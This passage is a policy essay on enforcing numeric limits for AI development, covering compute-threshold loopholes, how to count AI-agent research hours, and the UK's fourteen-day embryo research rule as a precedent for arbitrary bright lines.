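A rule like this would catch some evasions of a research limit but miss others, because a general rule against avoidance cannot fix a limit based on a bad proxy. If a laboratory sent its experiments through a sales team so that they would count as product testing, that would be hard to defend as reasonable. Switching to agents that do more in each hour would be easy to defend, since any company would want better agents. Nvidia's A800 chip would probably pass too, because officials had chosen to limit the speed of a chip's connections and a manufacturer could reasonably rely on that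 limit as written.

### Loopholes in limits on training

Some of these ideas already appear in proposals about AI. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined limits on the number of operations used to train a model. They looked at the EU's AI Act, where the line is 10²⁵ operations, and at a 2023 American executive order that set a reporting line of 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so their advice for the United States now matters mainly to people drafting a replacement. They describe four ways to build a more capable model without crossing such a line:

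| Technique | How it helps a developer stay below the line | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: training a finished model further | The law may not count the extra training | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Reuse: a new model learns from an older one | The new model may need up to ten times less training | Cover every model whose "teacher" was over the line, or lower the line tenfold |
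| Expansion: adding untrained parts to a trained model | This saves 20–76% of the training | Lower the line to a half or a fifth of its usual level |
| Heavier use: spending more computation on each answer | Spending 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 100 times more training | Convert the excess into training and add it |

The 15% figure is unusually well justified for a legal number. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% as much computation as the original training and rarely gives a model new general abilities. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of training that makes a detectable difference. In their data, a model's error varied by about 1% by chance, so an observer could be 95% sure of an improvement only if the error fell by about 2%. Error is proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.15,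 so a 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original computation. They rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

Fine-tuning with 15% of the original compute corresponds roughly to the smallest turn of the dial that Quinn's self-torturer could feel. But a developer could fine-tune in many smaller steps, so Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning that passes 15% "in one instance or in the aggregate". Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tunes it three times with 10²⁵ each. Each round is 12.5% of the original, so none would count alone. Together they come to 37.5%, so all three count, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is over the American line.

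The remedy for reuse is less precise. A developer could secretly train a huge model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller one that stays below the line. A rule covering every model trained this way would close the gap, but only if inspectors knew the larger model existed. Lowering the line tenfold wouldn't require that knowledge, but if most new models are trained partly on the output of older ones, the lower line would soon become the usual one.

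The EU has chosen a different number for a related problem, deciding when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The company takes them on if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) announced guidance meant to give companies legal certainty about their duties. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that officials judge significance case by case, but will generally presume it when the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Few modifications today are that large. The law firm Freshfields notes that if the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that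 pose systemic risks and a third of 10²³ for others.

The formula behind the 15% implies that a third more training lowers a model's error by about 4%. The Commission therefore tolerates roughly twice the smallest detectable improvement. Its one-third threshold also lets companies split a large modification between them. If five companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% as much computation as the original training, none would pass the threshold, though together they would have used 1.5 times the original amount. The Commission might still find a significant change, but it would have to rely on the vague test that the threshold was supposed to make easier to apply.

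The original developer gets no such allowance. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), everything the developer does to a model after the main training run, before or after release, belongs to the same model, so it cannot start a new count by calling a fine-tuned version a new model.

### What to add up in AI research

Operations are easy to add up because they are much alike. For AI assistance in research, lawmakers would first have to decide which work to count together, and that choice can matter more than the limit. Suppose a company has four teams that each run ten projects a year, all to improve the same family of models, and each project uses 600 hours of agents' work.

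| What the law adds up | Total hours |
|---|---|
| One project | 600 |
| The whole company, for a month | 2,000 |
| One team, for a year | 6,000 |
| The whole company, for a year | 24,000 |
| The family of models, over three years | 72,000 |

The company is far below a 10,000-hour limit on the first three counts and far above it on the last two, even though its conduct is the same in all five. Projects and teams are poor units because the company can easily redraw them. Tasks are worse because they are just as easy to rename and because automating one task for a year is hard to compare with automating twelve for a month.

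Counting hours across a whole family of models comes closest to measuring what people fear, and an inspector could trace the family through training records, much as the EU counts a developer's later work towards the original model. But if every new model inherits its ancestors' hours, the total can only rise, and even a very careful company will eventually pass any limit. Lawmakers would have to let old hours expire, perhaps after a year. A company could then stay under the limit by spreading its research out, which would matter little if the aim was to slow the research down.

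A yearly total for the whole company is the simplest choice and the hardest to evade by relabelling projects. But it treats a large company running hundreds of harmless projects like a small one running a single dangerous loop. Companies could also still split into separate companies, so the law would have to count subsidiaries and close partners together, as the American rule on remote access to chips already does with linked data centres.

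### Less warning, and what it buys

All of these devices except simple addition require a judgement about purpose, substance or reasonableness, so companies get less warning of what is illegal. Some will abandon harmless research to be safe. Others will be wrongly accused, and if evasion is rare, wrongful accusations may outnumber justified ones. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 groups of related projects, 40 of which companies have split to avoid a limit. If it recognises 90% of the evasions and wrongly suspects 5% of the rest, it will make 36 justified accusations and 48 wrongful ones. The regulator could reduce the damage by letting companies ask for a ruling on their plans in advance, though a busy laboratory might have to ask every week.

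A critic could fairly object that supporters of a bright line offered it as a way to avoid vague words, but now need words like "purpose" and "reasonable" to protect it. Supporters do have to give up the claim that a numerical limit will work on its own.

A vague question remains, but it is a different and usually easier one. The jury in Ratzlaf's case had to decide why he was taking cash to one bank after another, not how much cash is suspicious or at what amount an ordinary payment becomes laundering. A court could likewise find that a company had split a project to avoid a review without deciding where assistance turns into self-improvement. Most companies would never have to explain their motives, because they would be nowhere near the limit or would have crossed it openly and accepted the review.

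The American rules on cash and mergers also require less than a ban on research would, so there is less reason to evade them. The cash rule requires only a report, and the merger rule only a notice and a wait. Ratzlaf still risked prison to avoid a form that a bank would have filled in for him, but few companies would take a comparable risk to avoid reporting their agents' hours. Many more would take it if crossing 10,000 hours meant closing a project worth billions of dollars, and the courts would then have to judge companies' purpose in the cases where they had worked hardest to hide it.

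## Whether an arbitrary limit on research can last: the fourteen-day rule for human embryos

British scientists may not grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made this rule law in 1990. It is probably the closest precedent for a limit on AI-assisted research, because it sets a fixed time limit on research into a process with no natural break.

### How a committee chose fourteen days

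In 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body. No country had yet legislated on IVF, so in 1982 the British government appointed a committee of sixteen, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend what the law should be. Its hardest question was whether scientists could experiment on embryos and, if so, up to what age.

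*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the decision from the committee's files and from interviews. By November 1983, 284 people had written in to object to experiments on embryos, 123 to oppose IVF or surrogacy, and only eight to support IVF. Warnock privately had no objection to experiments at any stage but accepted that public feeling required a limit.

The committee's staff listed three possible limits: day 5 or 6, when an embryo starts to implant in the womb; day 11 or 12, when it finishes implanting; and day 14. A Home Office inspector had suggested 20 days. The staff warned that such limits were "somewhat arbitrary". People tended to base them on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive, so a technical advance could remove the reason for them.

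Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, gave a reason that did not depend on technology. The primitive streak, a line of cells along which the body begins to form, appears at around day 14. Until then an embryo may still become twins, or may not become a person at all, so one could argue that it is not yet an individual. The committee settled on 14 days in December 1983.

The biology did not convince everyone that an embryo's moral status changes at that point. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, said in 2008 that there isn't really a moment when an embryo becomes special, and called the justification for 14 days "a bit tortuous". Seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research. Warnock wanted a limit that people could check by counting days on a calendar. She preferred this to a stage of development because another scientist could propose a more important stage, or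 claim that a particular embryo was developing late.

The committee therefore accepted much of the continuum objection but still drew a line. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), Warnock later denied that the number was arbitrary in the sense that the committee "drew it out of a hat". She was right, since the committee had reasons to prefer about two weeks to two months. On Justice Holmes's view of legal lines, it did not also need a strong reason to prefer 14 days to 13 or 15, and it had none.

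### What the law forbids

Members of Parliament considered banning all embryo research but chose to permit it for limited purposes, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). No licence can permit keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the law assumes has happened by the end of the fourteenth day.

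The count starts on the day someone mixes the egg and sperm. If that is 1 March, the scientists must stop by the end of 14 March, or earlier if they see the streak. Time in a freezer does not count, so an embryo frozen at the end of 5 March and thawed three years later has nine days left. Breaking the limit is a crime, for which the 1990 Act set a maximum of ten years in prison.

The law also gives the regulator ways to find out whether a laboratory has broken the rule. Each licence names the premises and a person responsible for the work, laboratories must keep records, and inspectors normally visit once a year.

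The fourteen-day limit first appeared in a 1979 US government report and spread widely after Warnock's committee adopted it. Almost every country that expressly permits embryo research uses some version of it, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*. But it is not always law. In the United States it is a professional norm, and several Japanese guidelines that contain it are not backed by statute, according to *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public*.

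### What happened when scientists reached the limit

*The beginning of becoming a human* points out that in 1984 embryos could not survive in a dish for close to 14 days, so the limit fitted easily with embryologists' work. It began to matter only in 2016, when a British team and an American team grew embryos for about 13 days. *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule* says that both teams stopped for ethical reasons, not because the embryos could not have survived longer.

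The British scientists would have risked prison by continuing. The Americans also stopped, although, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes, they were only following an international norm. The two teams knew each other's work well because the British laboratory had taught the American one its method. In such a small field, a scientist who ignored the norm could expect colleagues to notice.

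Pressure on the limit then grew quickly. By 2020 other researchers had kept monkey embryos alive for up to 20 days, which suggested that human embryos could also survive past 14 days. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the ban on longer experiments from its guidelines. It now recommends letting specialised review bodies approve such experiments where they are legal and have public support.

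The British regulator, the HFEA, followed in November 2024, when its board decided to recommend a limit of 28 days, as Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. Only Parliament can amend the Act, and it has not done so. By mid-2026 laboratories were destroying embryos at 14 days because of the law and not for technical reasons, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which planned to publish a review of the rule that autumn. The council's *Public dialogue*, updated on 3 December 2026, still treats the future of the rule as an open question.

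Supporters of 28 days hope to learn why many pregnancies fail and how some birth defects arise, since scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks of development. They also cite a 2021 study of rare embryos from 16 to 19 days after fertilisation, in which the nervous system had not started to form. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes this finding as a possible reason to change the limit, but it supports a limit of 19 days better than one of 28. The hope of useful knowledge isn't a reason to stop at 28 days either, because scientists will presumably also have questions about later development.

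Some opponents reject all embryo research. Others accept the present rule but want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before anyone extends it, as the HFEA acknowledges. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports the extension, replies that the limit discourages researchers from even approaching 14 days. If so, they behave differently from the French firms that cluster just below 50 employees. The prison sentence may be one reason, and another may be that an experiment has little value if it must end just before the stage they want to study.

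### Embryo models and the edge of the definition

A fourteen-day limit still needs a definition of the embryos it applies to. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later learned to make embryos by cloning, which involves putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, without fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, an anti-abortion campaigner, argued in court that the Act did not cover these embryos. The Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report* recounts that he won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords, which held that the regulator's powers covered embryos however scientists made them. Parliament has since removed the words about fertilisation from the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*.

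Stem-cell-based embryo models are a harder case. In these models, stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue, organise themselves into structures that resemble parts or stages of an embryo. Researchers developed them partly because real embryos are scarce and partly because of the fourteen-day rule, according to *Bioengineering in vitro models of embryonic development*. By 2021 the models were coming to resemble real embryos more closely and at later stages.

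A crude embryo model may serve the purpose of the fourteen-day rule very well, because scientists can learn from it without using an embryo. A model becomes a way round the rule only as it comes close to being an embryo. One could then compare it to the chips that Nvidia redesigned to fall below an export limit, which still gave buyers much of what the limit was meant to restrict. The committee avoided the continuum of embryo development by counting days, but thirty years later scientists created another continuum, between a clump of cells and an embryo, and nobody can say exactly where on it a model becomes a way round the rule.

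Countries regulate embryo models differently. Australia interprets its law as treating the models as embryos, which has effectively halted the research. In Britain the models remain outside the Act, and scientists have had a voluntary code since 2024. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to state that the models are not embryos and to ban anyone from implanting one in a person or an animal. Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* reports that the council would also forbid models that can feel pain or have awareness, if scientists ever become able to make them.

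A ban on self-improvement could face the same problem if it defined the banned activity by today's methods. If it forbade AI systems from training their successors, a company might instead have AI improve the software around an existing model, or combine several existing models into a better one. A court might count either method as self-improvement, just as the House of Lords treated cloned embryos as embryos, but lawmakers could not rely on that.

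### A lasting limit or an untested one

The rule's supporters have good evidence. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) calls it a notable success and credits its clarity, stability and the public trust it has built. The limit has stayed the same in British law for 36 years. When scientists finally reached it, they stopped, and the regulator openly asked for a new limit instead of letting laboratories continue to day 15 and then day 16.

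A sceptic can answer that the rule held only until it began to restrict research. For its first 26 years, no laboratory could have broken it. Within five years of scientists coming close to the limit, their international society had dropped its prohibition on exceeding it, and after eight years the British regulator wanted to double the limit to 28 days.

As the sceptic says, the first 26 years are weak evidence that an arbitrary limit can withstand pressure. But the law has also held for the ten years since, while the professional guideline has not. A scientific society can revise its own guidelines, as AI companies have revised their own thresholds, but British scientists would have to persuade Parliament to change the law. The case therefore supports limits that the people bound by them cannot change on their own.

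The fourteen-day limit stayed in place while the range of permitted research grew. Franklin quotes a comparison by Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who describe how the regulator approved one new practice after another, including research on cloned embryos and on embryos made with animal eggs. Jasanoff and Metzler see this as a success because extensive public consultation came before each step, though someone who opposed embryo research in 1990 might call it a slippery slope.

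### How the conditions differ in AI research

A limit on embryo research was unusually easy to enforce. Scientists need a licence before they begin, and they depend on embryos that patients donate through licensed clinics. Nobody needs a licence to automate AI research, although Khanna's proposal would require one for training the most advanced models. Inspectors could visit every leading AI company, but they would struggle to find a small group working in secret.

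Counting days is also a better way to measure an embryo's development than any available way to measure AI progress. An embryo at day 14 is at about the same stage now as one was in 1990, and scientists cannot make it develop ten times as fast. Under a fixed cap on the size of training runs, however, developers can train more capable models each year as training methods improve.

Commercial pressure on the embryo limit was weak. IVF clinics usually transfer or freeze embryos within a week of fertilisation, so a multi-billion-dollar industry can obey the rule without losing revenue. The scientists who wanted to go further hoped for discoveries and publications, and reaching day 15 would not have helped them reach day 16 any sooner. By contrast, an AI company that automates more of its research may earn more and also automate the rest faster.

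Embryologists also had a reason to welcome the limit, because Parliament might otherwise have banned their work. The letters to Warnock's committee suggested that many people would have approved of a ban. AI companies can already automate as much research as they like, so they would only lose from a limit, unless they came to expect a stricter ban or wanted protection from their rivals.

Lawmakers could still copy the fourteen-day rule's timing by setting a limit that no company has reached. A ban on research with no human involvement would barely restrict companies today, just as the fourteen-day rule barely restricted scientists in 1990. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so such a ban might start to restrict companies within two years, compared with 26 for the fourteen-day rule. That would leave much less time to train inspectors, settle the definitions and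 build the kind of professional norm that led the American team to stop without a law requiring it.
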